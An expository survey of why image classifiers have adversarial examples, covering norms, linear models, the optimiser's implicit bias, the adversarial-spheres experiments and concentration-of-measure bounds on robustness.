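# High-dimensional geometry, the optimiser and the persistence of adversarial examples

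## Adversarial examples, dimension and the choice of solution

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered within a small, stated distance so that a trained classifier mislabels it. In the best-known cases, a network labels a photograph correctly, but gives it a different label, often with high confidence, after the attacker changes each pixel by an amount too slight to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this to GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, by changing pixels by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Random noise of the same size usually leaves the label unchanged.

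A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, so a classifier treats it as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions (the ambient dimension, written d below). One family of theories attributes adversarial examples to the geometry of such spaces. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to any region of substantial volume, a fact called concentration of measure, and the region where a classifier errs may be large enough for this to apply. A second line of work focuses on the training procedure. A modern network can fit its training data in many ways, some robust and some fragile, and the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, influences which one training produces.

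### Measuring a small change

Whether a change to an image counts as small depends on how it is measured, and the field uses three norms. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. The same change can have very different sizes under the three norms. If an attacker shifts all 3,072 values of an image by one brightness step out of 255, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change measures 0.004 in l-infinity, 0.22 in l2 and 12 in l1. None of the three matches how large a change looks to a person. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that l-infinity gives the same size to a change in one corner pixel and to the same change across the whole picture.

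The robustness radius of an input is the smallest change, in a stated norm, that moves it across the classifier's decision boundary. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried within a given distance. A successful attack proves that the radius is no larger than the change it used, but a failed attack may have missed a change that would have worked, so a robust accuracy of 50% measured by attacks means the true figure is at most 50%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) contrasts attacks with certificates, which are proofs that no change within some distance can alter the prediction.

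### What counts as a mistake

Three definitions of an adversarial example circulate, and theorems that look contradictory sometimes just use different ones. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort them by what the prediction on the altered input has to differ from:

- the true label of the altered input, so that the attacker has reached the error set, the set of inputs on which the classifier is wrong;
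- the classifier's own prediction on the original input;
- the true label of the original input.

The three definitions of an adversarial example agree if the classifier labelled the original input correctly and the alteration is too small to change the true label. Both conditions nearly always hold for a good classifier and a faint change to a photograph, so *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) treats the definitions as almost equivalent in practice.

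The definitions disagree when a small change to an input can also change its true label. Diochnos and colleagues show this with strings of bits. Suppose the correct rule calls a string positive when every bit on a certain list is 1, and a learner has found exactly that rule. The error set is then empty, so under the first definition no adversarial example exists at any distance. Yet flipping one listed bit of a positive string changes both the prediction and the true label, and the second and third definitions count this as a successful attack. A theorem about error sets therefore does not apply to a perfect classifier, while a theorem about changed predictions may treat a change as a failure even when the answer ought to change.

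### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the radius has an exact formula. The classifier computes a score, w·x + b, where x is the input, w is the vector of weights and b is a constant, and it picks the class by the sign of the score. A change δ to the input moves the score by w·δ. The attacker must bring the score to zero to reach the boundary, so we only need to work out how far a change of size ε can move the score.

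Under an l-infinity limit, each coordinate may move by ε in either direction. The best choice is to move every coordinate against the sign of its weight, and the total movement is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, that is, ε times the l1 norm of w. An l2 limit makes it best to move straight along w, which yields ε times the l2 norm of w. Under an l1 limit the attacker spends the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight, for a movement of ε times the l-infinity norm of w. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on such products, guarantees that nothing does better. The norm of the weights that goes with a given attack is called the dual norm, and

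robustness radius = |w·x + b| / (dual norm of w).

A linear classifier with weights (3, −4) and no constant gives the input (4, 0) a score of 12. The l-infinity radius is 12/7, about 1.7, the l2 radius is 12/5 and the l1 radius is 12/4. The same calculation holds approximately for a neural network over short distances, with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input in place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues uses this approximation to attack a network in a single step, moving every input coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

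### Many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear case to argue that dimension alone can produce adversarial examples. If a linear model has d weights with average absolute value m, the worst change of l-infinity size ε moves the score by ε·m·d. For a fixed m, this effect grows in proportion to d, while the l-infinity size of the change stays at ε.

Suppose all d weights have size m, and random noise moves each coordinate up or down by ε, independently and with equal probability. The resulting changes to the score mostly cancel, and their total has mean zero and typical size ε·m·√d. The worst case therefore moves the score √d times as far as random noise does, or about 55 times as far for 3,072 inputs. This ratio is largest when the weights are equal in size. In general, it is the l1 norm of the weights divided by their l2 norm, and it falls to 1 if only one weight is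 nonzero.

The experiments are consistent with this arithmetic. A logistic regression (a linear classifier) that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error once the attacker could move each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small neural network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% of such attacked images wrong. Training it with random noise of the same size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, because random noise almost never points in the direction that causes errors. Training on attacked images reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

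Tanay and Griffin doubted that high dimension causes adversarial examples. They agreed that the effect of the attack grows with d, but argued that the score grows too, as long as the weights and pixels keep the same typical sizes, and that the radius depends on the ratio of the two. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 by interpolation, added a little noise, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had 2.7% error. The attack needed an l2 change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one to get 99% of the test digits misclassified. Both are a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the attack was no less visible with fifty times as many dimensions.

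They also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the noise and gives equal weight to every pixel in the right half. Moving an image along the gradient to the decision boundary turns its whole right half grey, and a person would then be undecided too.

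This objection does not change the factor of 55, because dividing both movements by the same score leaves their ratio the same. But the factor does not imply that the radius must shrink as d grows. The radius shrinks if the classifier puts weight on extra coordinates that contribute nothing to the score on ordinary inputs, because each one adds to the dual norm and gives the attacker another coordinate to exploit. It need not shrink if the extra coordinates repeat the signal, as interpolated pixels do. Tanay, in *Adversarial Examples, Explained*, concludes that high dimension is "neither necessary nor sufficient" and that the direction of the weight vector matters instead. In his account, a linear classifier that overfits tilts its boundary until it lies close to the data, and a stronger penalty on large weights tilts it back. He says the boundaries of deep networks are too convoluted for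 this account to apply, but it still shifts attention from the input space to the solution that training picks.

### Many perfect fits

A model with more weights than training examples can usually fit every example exactly in infinitely many ways. Suppose a linear model has two weights and no constant term, and its only training example has input (2, 1) and target score 5. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 give zero training error. These solutions form a line that includes (2, 1), (2.5, 0) and (0, 5), and the training error gives no reason to prefer one to another.

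An optimiser's tendency to reach one particular solution among many that fit equally well is called its implicit bias. Suppose gradient descent starts at (0, 0) and takes very small steps. Each step is a multiple of the training input (2, 1), because no other direction changes the error to first order, so the weights move along that direction until they meet the line of solutions at (2, 1). This solution has the smallest l2 norm of all the perfect fits, even though the objective has no term that favours a small norm. Zhao proves the general version, for any number of weights and any set of linear equations that has a solution.

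The bias depends on the whole procedure, including the starting point and how the weights are parameterised. Starting from (−1, 2), the same algorithm ends at (1, 3). If each weight is instead the square of another number, and gradient descent adjusts those numbers from tiny positive values, the weights approach (2.5, 0), which has the smallest l1 norm of any fit without negative weights. Different optimisers can also favour different norms.

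By the dual-norm formula, these choices affect robustness. The table gives the distance from the training input to the boundary, where the score is zero, for four perfect fits.

| Weights | l1 radius | l2 radius | l-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.5 | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| (2.5, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1.67, 1.67) | 3 | 2.12 | 1.5 |
| (0, 5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fit with the smallest l2 norm has the largest l2 radius. The best fit against l-infinity attacks is the one with the smallest l1 norm, and the best against l1 attacks is the one with the smallest l-infinity norm, (1.67, 1.67). The fit (0, 5) is worse than the others against all three attacks, even though it has the same training error. The smallest norm gives the largest radius here only because all four fits give the training input the same score. On a new input the scores differ too, so the fit with the smallest norm may not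 have the largest radius.

### Three questions and five worlds

A trained classifier may be vulnerable to adversarial examples for one of three reasons: no robust classifier exists for the task, one exists but can't be learned from the available data with a feasible amount of computation, or one can be learned but the optimiser in use doesn't find it. Geometric arguments mostly concern the first possibility, and arguments about implicit bias the third.

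A finer version comes from learning theory. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable. Later that year Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, noticed a missing case, and Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, set out the resulting list as five "worlds":

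1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Robust classifiers exist, but none that a computer can evaluate efficiently.
3. An efficient robust classifier exists, but learning it takes too much data.
4. The data suffice, but the computation needed to learn it is infeasible.
5. Efficient learning from modest data is possible, and the right algorithm may simply be missing.

In the first world no robust classifier exists, and in the second none exists that one could actually run. In the third and fourth, a usable robust classifier exists but cannot be learned. In World 5, the optimiser is the only remaining explanation for adversarial examples.

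Bubeck and colleagues support the case for World 1 with a theorem of Fawzi and colleagues about images that a smooth function generates from Gaussian random numbers. A modest change to those numbers makes any classifier fail, and if the function is smooth enough, the image also changes little. The human eye is evidence against World 1, because it seems to classify pictures robustly with few errors. Bubeck and colleagues suspect that real images would need a function too steep for the theorem to be very informative.

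The example for World 2 uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches n/2 random bits into n bits that no fast algorithm can distinguish from random ones. One class holds the generator's outputs and the other holds truly random strings. The outputs are so sparse among all n-bit strings that the rule "is this near an output?" separates the classes with a very large margin, but no fast program can apply the rule. Accurate ordinary classification is also infeasible in this example. Degwekar and colleagues then built tasks where ordinary classification is easy and only robust classification is infeasible.

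World 3 has a milder example, which Bubeck and colleagues credit to Schmidt and colleagues. A learner can tell two Gaussian clouds in d dimensions apart after a single example, but needs at least on the order of √d examples to be robust to l-infinity changes of constant size. Bubeck and colleagues then showed that this gap cannot be very large. If a robust classifier exists among N candidates, a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of N is enough to find one that is nearly as robust, provided the learner can try every candidate. For the two clouds, that is roughly d examples. A shortage of data alone therefore seems unlikely to explain adversarial examples, though the exhaustive search may take exponential time.

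World 4, the remaining case, concerns computation. Bubeck and colleagues used a generator whose outputs are easy to recognise with a secret key, then added one coordinate that states the label. An ordinary learner reads that coordinate and classifies perfectly. If an attacker overwrites it, the learner has to break the cipher to classify correctly. Degwekar and colleagues found a flaw in this construction. Even with the key, the known fast classifier for the task tolerates only a constant number of altered bits. Their own construction tolerates changes to an eighth of all bits.

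They also proved a converse that makes World 4 seem unlikely in practice. Any task of this kind yields a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert, and so provides a basis for secret-key cryptography. They write that it would be very surprising if classifying natural images did that, and their hopeful interpretation is that robust classifiers for natural tasks are within reach. The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because their definition of "hard to learn" requires a single efficient attacker to defeat every efficient learner. A task could be hard to learn in some weaker sense without providing a basis for cryptography.

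Khoury (2020), in *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, also believes that practical problems most likely belong to World 5, and therefore studies which solutions common optimisers find. Nobody has proved this belief for images. A task can belong to World 5 even if every network trained on it is fragile, because the worlds describe what some algorithm could do. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that a large enough network can represent a function that resists attack, but that ordinary training does not require it to learn one.

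## Two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions

Nobody can write down the correct classifier for photographs, so when a network is fragile, it is hard to tell whether a robust solution exists. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) avoided this difficulty by using an artificial task whose perfect solution is known. Each input is a random point on the surface of one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, both centred on the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the point lies on.

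Only the input's distance from the origin matters. A classifier that labels points "inner" up to a distance of 1.15 and "outer" beyond it makes no mistakes, and an attacker has to move a point by at least 0.15 to change its label. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) points out that no classifier can guarantee more than 0.15 for both classes, because the spheres are only 0.3 apart. So a robust classifier exists and can be computed efficiently, which rules out the first two of the five worlds.

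### No errors in 20 million tests

Gilmer and colleagues first trained a network with two hidden layers and 1,000 ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. They used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, for a million training steps. Each step used 50 freshly drawn points, so the network saw 50 million points. They tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere and observed no errors. With 95% confidence, the error rate on each sphere is therefore below about 3 in 10 million.

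An attack still found errors by starting from a random point, repeatedly moving it in the direction that raised the network's confidence in the wrong class, then rescaling it to its original length. The altered point stayed on its sphere and kept its true label, so any error found this way is an adversarial example under all three definitions. The mean l2 distance from a random point to the nearest error the attack found was 0.18, whereas two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

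The errors were even closer when the attacker could also leave the sphere. The nearest point between the spheres that the network assigned to the outer class was on average 0.08 away, about half the minimum of 0.15 for the perfect classifier. These points were on average 1.07 from the centre, so most of the movement was outward.

Two-dimensional slices through the input space help explain how 20 million tests could miss the errors. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary is close to the ideal circle of radius 1.15. If one of the directions points from the origin to an adversarial example, the boundary is badly warped, and the network confidently assigns some points more than 2 from the origin to the inner sphere. In a slice along two such directions, it misclassifies the entire outer circle. But slices along adversarial directions make up so little of a 500-dimensional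 sphere that random points almost never fall near them.

The same network, trained on 100 points in two dimensions, made no errors on either circle. The highest dimension in which Gilmer and colleagues could train a ReLU network without an attack finding errors was about 60.

### Most of a sphere lies near its equator

A point's height is its coordinate in some chosen direction, which can be any direction, and the equator is the set of points at height zero. On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, a random point is equally likely to have any height between −1 and 1, so 10% of the surface has a height within 0.1 of zero.

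In 500 dimensions, the squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/500 on average and a typical height is 1/√500, or about 0.045. For large d, the height of a random point is approximately normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. For d = 500, about 97% of the surface lies within 0.1 of the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north.

Almost every point is therefore close to any given hemisphere. The northern hemisphere and everything within 0.1 of it cover about 98.7% of the sphere. This is an example of concentration of measure, which Zhao states more generally. If a set covers at least half of the sphere, the share of points farther than r from it is at most 2·exp(−c·d·r²), where c is a fixed positive constant. Because d multiplies r² in the exponent, the distance needed to cover a given share of the sphere shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

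A much smaller set grows just as fast once it reaches the region near the equator, where most of the sphere's area lies. In 500 dimensions, the northernmost 1% of the sphere starts only 0.104 above the equator. Adding every point within 0.104 of this cap extends it to the equator, so it covers half of the sphere. Extending it by the same distance again brings the coverage to 99%.

### The errors that stay farthest away

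A spherical cap is the set of all points on a sphere above a given height. The isoperimetric inequality sets a minimum on how much a set of a given size grows when we add every point within some distance of it. In the plane, a disc has the shortest boundary of all regions with the same area, so a thin border around it adds the least new area. On a sphere, the set that grows least is a cap. If a classifier's errors form many scattered patches instead of a single cap of the same total size, the patches have more boundary in total, and more points lie close to an error.

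Gilmer and colleagues cite Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman (1977) for the result that, among all error sets of a given size, a cap has the largest average distance from a random point. The average distance for a cap is therefore an upper limit for every classifier with the same error rate.

Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, and suppose that these errors form a cap. The cap has to start at the height that a random point exceeds with probability μ. In the normal approximation this height is Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d, where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves the same formula in the limit of large d. A typical point is near the equator, and the shortest way from there to a low cap runs almost straight up, so the distance is close to the height itself. Points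 a little north of the equator are closer and points a little south are farther away, and these differences nearly cancel in the average. Hence, for error rates well below one half,

average distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√d.

Gilmer and colleagues' proof sketch has an extra factor of √2. They plot their line without this factor, and it closely matches the distances they measured by sampling a million points around simulated caps.

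For d = 500 the formula gives these limits:

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest possible average distance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.27 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.30 |

A model has to cut its error rate by a factor of a billion to triple the distance from 0.10 to 0.30. The normal approximation is rough in the last row, since a cap that starts at a height of 0.3 actually covers about one part in 300 billion. The limit also shrinks as the dimension grows, from about 0.33 in 50 dimensions to 0.01 in 50,000 at an error rate of 1%.

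The gap between the spheres is also 0.3. So unless a model misclassifies fewer than about one in 100 billion points, the average inner point is closer to a misclassified point on its own sphere than to any point on the outer sphere. A test on 20 million points is too small to show whether a model's error rate is that low.

The distance limit concerns the worst change of a given size. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* applies the cap formula to random changes, with a more favourable result. In the problem it analyses, if a classifier may fail on a small fixed fraction of the possible changes, the accuracy lost by making it robust falls towards zero as d grows.

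### Trained networks against the limit

The limit is an upper bound on the average distance to the nearest error, but a trained network's errors could be much closer. Gilmer and colleagues compared three architectures: the ReLU network above, a larger one with eight layers and over 29 million weights, and a simpler "quadratic" network. They trained each on between 1,000 and 100,000 points, or on an unlimited supply, and measured the networks repeatedly during training. In every case the average distance was close to the limit for the network's error rate at that moment. Some snapshots were slightly above the limit because of measurement noise.

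This suggests that training placed the errors about as far from typical points as geometry allows. The evidence is limited because attacks give only upper bounds on the distance to the nearest error, so the true distances may fall further short of the limit. The comparison also covers only networks with error rates high enough for errors to appear among 100,000 random points.

The first network, with no errors in 20 million tests, was beyond that range, and it did not reach the limit. At an error rate of 3 in 10 million, a cap would be 0.22 from the average point, but the attack found errors at 0.18. The difference would be larger if the true error rate were lower or the true distance shorter. A somewhat more robust solution was therefore possible at the same accuracy, but training didn't find it.

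One reason might be batch normalisation, a step in that network which rescales each unit's values using statistics of the current batch. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) tested it on the two-dimensional version of the task, with 500 training points and five random starts, and found that it reduced robustness and made training less stable. The effect on circles may differ in size from the effect in 500 dimensions, but it shows that network design can matter on this task.

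Errors can also be tied to the training examples. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) describes large ReLU networks trained on spheres with radii 1 and 1.1. When each of 65,536 training points was moved straight across to the other sphere, the network misclassified all of them. The move changes the true label but not the prediction, so these points count as adversarial examples only under the first definition, which is based on the error set. The effect needs a sufficiently large network and depends on the gap between the spheres. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors always gather in one simple cap, although a network could have both kinds of error.

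### A network whose perfect solutions are known

The boundary of a ReLU network is too complicated to write down, which is why Gilmer and colleagues also studied the quadratic network. It has one hidden layer, in which each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it. The output adds up these squares, multiplies the total by one number and adds another. After a suitable rotation of the coordinates, the score has the form

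α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

where the z's are the rotated coordinates of the input and the α's depend on the weights. The network answers "outer" if the score is positive, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid.

The inner point on the first axis has z₁ = 1 and all other coordinates zero. Its score is α₁ − 1, so the network misclassifies it if α₁ is greater than 1. The outer point on the same axis has a score of 1.69·α₁ − 1, so the network misclassifies it if α₁ is less than 1/1.69, or about 0.59. The network classifies every point on both spheres correctly if and only if every coefficient is between 0.59 and 1. Setting them all to 1/1.15², about 0.76, gives the ideal boundary, halfway between the spheres.

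The network can classify most points correctly even when some coefficients are wrong. To estimate the error rate on the inner sphere, Gilmer and colleagues generate a random point by drawing 500 independent standard normal numbers, u₁ to u₅₀₀, and dividing the resulting vector by its length. The network misclassifies the point when the sum of (αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² is positive. By the central limit theorem, this sum is approximately normal, with mean Σ(αᵢ − 1) and variance 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)². If the coefficients average well below 1 and do not vary too much, the error rate is tiny even when many are out of range.

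Suppose, for instance, that half the coefficients are 1.1, which is too large, and half are 0.7. If S is the share of an inner point's squared length that falls on the first half of the coordinates, the network errs when 0.7 + 0.4·S exceeds 1, which means when S exceeds three quarters. In two dimensions this happens on a third of the circle. In 500 dimensions S rarely strays from one half by more than 0.1, and the error rate is below one in a trillion. Yet an attacker can raise S from one half to three quarters by moving the point 0.26. (The normal estimate gives just under one in a trillion here and the exact rate is tens of thousands of times smaller, so estimates this far into the tail are very rough.)

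### What training did with the quadratic network

A network with 1,000 hidden units, trained on the same 50 million fresh points, ended with all 500 coefficients in the correct range and had no adversarial examples on either sphere.

Gilmer and colleagues then trained the same network by reusing a fixed set of points. They give the size of this set as a million in the text and 100,000 in a figure caption. The trained network made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but 394 of its 500 coefficients were out of range. They estimated its error rate at about one in 100 billion, but warned that the approximation may not be accurate for such rare events. If any coefficient is out of range, the network must misclassify some points on the spheres, and an attacker who knows the coefficients can find them.

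They also trained the network on a fixed set of points, starting from a perfect solution. At the start, every coefficient was in the correct range, and the network gave the outer class a probability of 0.0016 for points on the inner sphere and 0.9994 for points on the outer sphere. Adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. After that, the average loss on test points kept falling, while the worst-case loss rose steeply and more and more coefficients left the correct range.

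Gilmer and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. The cross-entropy loss rewards extra confidence even on points that the network already classifies correctly, so it still has a slope at a perfect solution, and the optimiser follows that slope. The error estimate suggests why this can take the coefficients out of the correct range. On a typical point the score depends mostly on the average of the coefficients, so individual coefficients can drift to fit accidents of the training sample with almost no increase in average loss. Points near the axes, where a single coefficient decides the answer, hardly ever occur in the sample.

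The experiment provides limited evidence about the optimiser. Training started at a robust solution and moved away from it, but the solutions it moved to had a lower average loss. In the earlier examples of implicit bias, by contrast, the optimiser selected among equally good fits. Gilmer and colleagues did not repeat the run with plain gradient descent or any other optimiser, so the result can't be attributed to Adam in particular. The same procedure succeeded with enough fresh data, so the shortage of data mattered at least as much as the algorithm in this case.

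In 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units must make errors on the outer sphere, because at least 1,000 of its 2,000 coefficients are zero. Gilmer and colleagues trained one and estimated error rates of only 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer. A network half the necessary size therefore looks perfect in any feasible test, and its average training loss also gives little sign that it is too small.

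### Where the limit applies

The limit on distance holds for any model with a given error rate, whatever its architecture or training. It does not imply that a model must have errors. The threshold at 1.15 has none, and neither does the quadratic network trained on 50 million fresh points, so the formula gives no limit for either. High dimension brings errors close to typical points once some exist, but why any exist is a separate question. On this task, the answers involve the data, the size of the network and the training objective. Gilmer and colleagues similarly describe their theorem as reducing the question of vulnerability to the question of why a small amount of error remains.

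The limit also requires data spread evenly over the whole sphere. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) treats isoperimetry of this kind as an assumption about the data distribution that a proof must state and that may not hold. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises similar results for points spread evenly over a ball or a cube, but images are not spread evenly over any of these shapes.

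Gilmer and colleagues tested the assumption on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. A sphere varies equally in all directions, whereas most of the variation in MNIST is in about 100 directions. They placed a flat boundary across the direction in which the images vary most, so that 1% of the training images lay beyond it, and treated the region beyond the boundary as an error set. This region also contained about 1% of the test images, and its average l2 distance from a test image was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network they trained had a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, but its average distance to an error was only 1.3. Another group's network had 1.4% error and an estimated distance of 5.0, though the true distance is probably somewhat smaller.

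On MNIST, then, the error rate alone does not force errors to be as close to the data as they are in an ordinary network. The flat boundary is an artificial error set, and a stricter limit on distance might hold for the error sets that trained networks produce. Still, the network with twice the error rate and almost four times the distance suggests that training can achieve some of the possible increase in distance. Zhao asks whether the sphere result explains adversarial examples in practice and answers "likely not by itself".

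Measurements on colour photographs give a similar result. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the nearest point on the decision boundary, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The boundary was close in all of them, and its distance grew only slowly from one direction to the next. The training method affected the distance much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. Adversarial training, which trains on the worst change to each example within a chosen distance, moved the boundary further away. These distances are not directly comparable with the limit for the spheres, because they are measured in any direction,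 including towards images that no camera would produce. The sphere theorem applies only to the distance to errors among the data.

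## Images in the unit cube, and the same photographs at rising resolution

The limit for the spheres assumes data spread evenly over a sphere and applies only to classifiers that already make errors. An image with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1 is a point in the unit cube, which has one dimension for each value. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved a bound for data in this cube that also applies to perfect classifiers.

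### How much of the cube can be safe

The theorem makes two assumptions. The inputs of a class follow a probability density on the cube that never exceeds some number U, and the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the cube's volume. A random input from the class is then either misclassified or has an adversarial example within l2 distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

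(The published statement has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected this misprint from the proof.)

In the proof, a point is safe if the classifier gives it the label of its class and no change of size ε or less alters that label. Points with other labels fill at least half the cube. Adding every point within ε of them leaves only the safe points, and few remain because volume concentrates in the cube much as it does on the sphere. Shafahi and colleagues get the exact bound from the isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian data. They turn a Gaussian random vector into a uniform point in the cube by a map that shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), or about 2.5. Expanding a set in the cube by ε therefore adds at least as much as expanding the corresponding Gaussian set by 2.5ε. The safe points then have a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε), and multiplying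 this by U gives an upper bound on their share of the class.

For U = 1 and ε = 2, at most 3 inputs in 10 million are safe. In 3,072 dimensions, two random points in the cube are typically 23 apart. A change of 2 is a root-mean-square change of 0.036 per value, or 9 brightness steps out of 255. The formula does not contain d, but distances in the cube grow with √d, so the same l2 change becomes less visible as images get larger.

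The density can stay at or below 1 only if the class fills the whole cube evenly, so that its images look like static. Two such classes would be identical. A more sensible example is ten classes that each fill a separate tenth of the cube, so that U = 10. A perfect classifier exists for this task, yet at most 3 inputs in a million are safe. Under the theorem, a change of label counts as adversarial even if the input has really moved into another class. No optimiser can make more inputs safe, because the classes are too close together.

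### A slightly smaller box

If U = exp(0.1·d), which is about exp(307) for d = 3,072, the formula gives a negative number, and so guarantees nothing, until ε reaches 9.8. At ε = 10 it guarantees that all but about 2 inputs in 100,000 are vulnerable. A change of 9.8 amounts to 45 brightness steps per value, which is plainly visible.

Even a mild restriction on the images makes U this large. A class that fills a box with sides of length 0.905 has this density, because 0.905 multiplied by itself 3,072 times is about exp(−307). Leaving out the brightest tenth of the scale for every pixel is therefore enough to weaken the bound from 2 to almost 10. More generally, if U = exp(a·d), the bound starts to apply at a root-mean-square change of about √(a/π), so it no longer tightens as the dimension grows.

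A large U does not make a task safe, however. If all the classes share a smaller box, one can stretch it back into a unit cube and apply the theorem again. The risk depends on how concentrated each class is within the space the classes share.

The choice of norm matters too. The formula for l-infinity changes is the same as for l2, so it gives no information about a change of 0.03 per value, even when U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues found sets that nearly match this weak bound, so a better proof could not improve it much. They also proved a bound for attackers who may change a few values by any amount. For U = 1 and d = 3,072, changing 200 values is enough to cause an error on all but about 4 inputs in a million.

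### Any concentrated distribution

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a result that doesn't depend on the shape of the space. They use the concentration function α(b), which is the largest share of the data that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half the data. If a classifier's error rate exceeds α(b), more than half of inputs lie within b of an error.

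Suppose, for contradiction, that at least half of the inputs are farther than b from every error. By the definition of α, all but a share α(b) of the inputs lie within b of this half. The errors make up more than α(b), so at least one of them must also lie within b of this half, which contradicts the assumption. More than half of the inputs are therefore within b of an error, and by the definition of α again, all but a share α(b′) are within b + b′ of one.

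If a classifier takes 3,072 independent values as input and has 1% error, the theorem shows that an attacker who may change 169 of them can raise the error to 99%. As on the spheres, this limit applies to every optimiser except one that removes all errors.

The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether photographs form a concentrated distribution. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) showed that an attacker can find adversarial changes in polynomial time in some concentrated spaces, but cautioned that the result does not rule out robust classifiers for images or speech.

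### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a function called a generator turns k independent standard normal numbers into an image. The generator's Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. If a classifier splits the generated images into two equally likely classes, at least half of them lie within 0.67·L of an image with a different prediction. With ten equally likely classes, the distance is 0.36·L. If no class contains more than half of the images, over 80% of images are within 2·L of one with a different prediction.

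These distances are small relative to the images' length if k is large, because Fawzi and colleagues scale the images to a typical length of about √k. With L = 1, a change of 2 is 20% of the length for k = 100 and 2% for k = 10,000. The number of pixels does not appear in the result, so a high-resolution image with few underlying sources of variation may be no more vulnerable than a small one.

The bound holds for every classifier, including a perfect one, because it concerns changes in the prediction. No optimiser can find a classifier that beats it. The bound is exact when the classifier's boundary is flat in the space of the k numbers and the generator stretches all distances equally. Switching from one accurate classifier to another does not help much either. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two classifiers that rarely disagree on ordinary images share adversarial examples for most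 of those images.

Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision really does resist small changes, no smooth generator with a large k can describe natural images.

### Smooth fits to noisy labels

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) sets a limit on how smoothly a model with a given number of parameters can fit noisy data. Suppose a model with p parameters is trained on n examples in d dimensions, with noisy labels and inputs that satisfy a form of isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function is nearly constant on most of them. With high probability, every function the model can represent that fits the training labels more closely than the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of √(nd/p). To fit the data this closely without the Lipschitz constant growing, the model therefore needs on the order of nd parameters, whereas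 n are usually enough just to fit the data.

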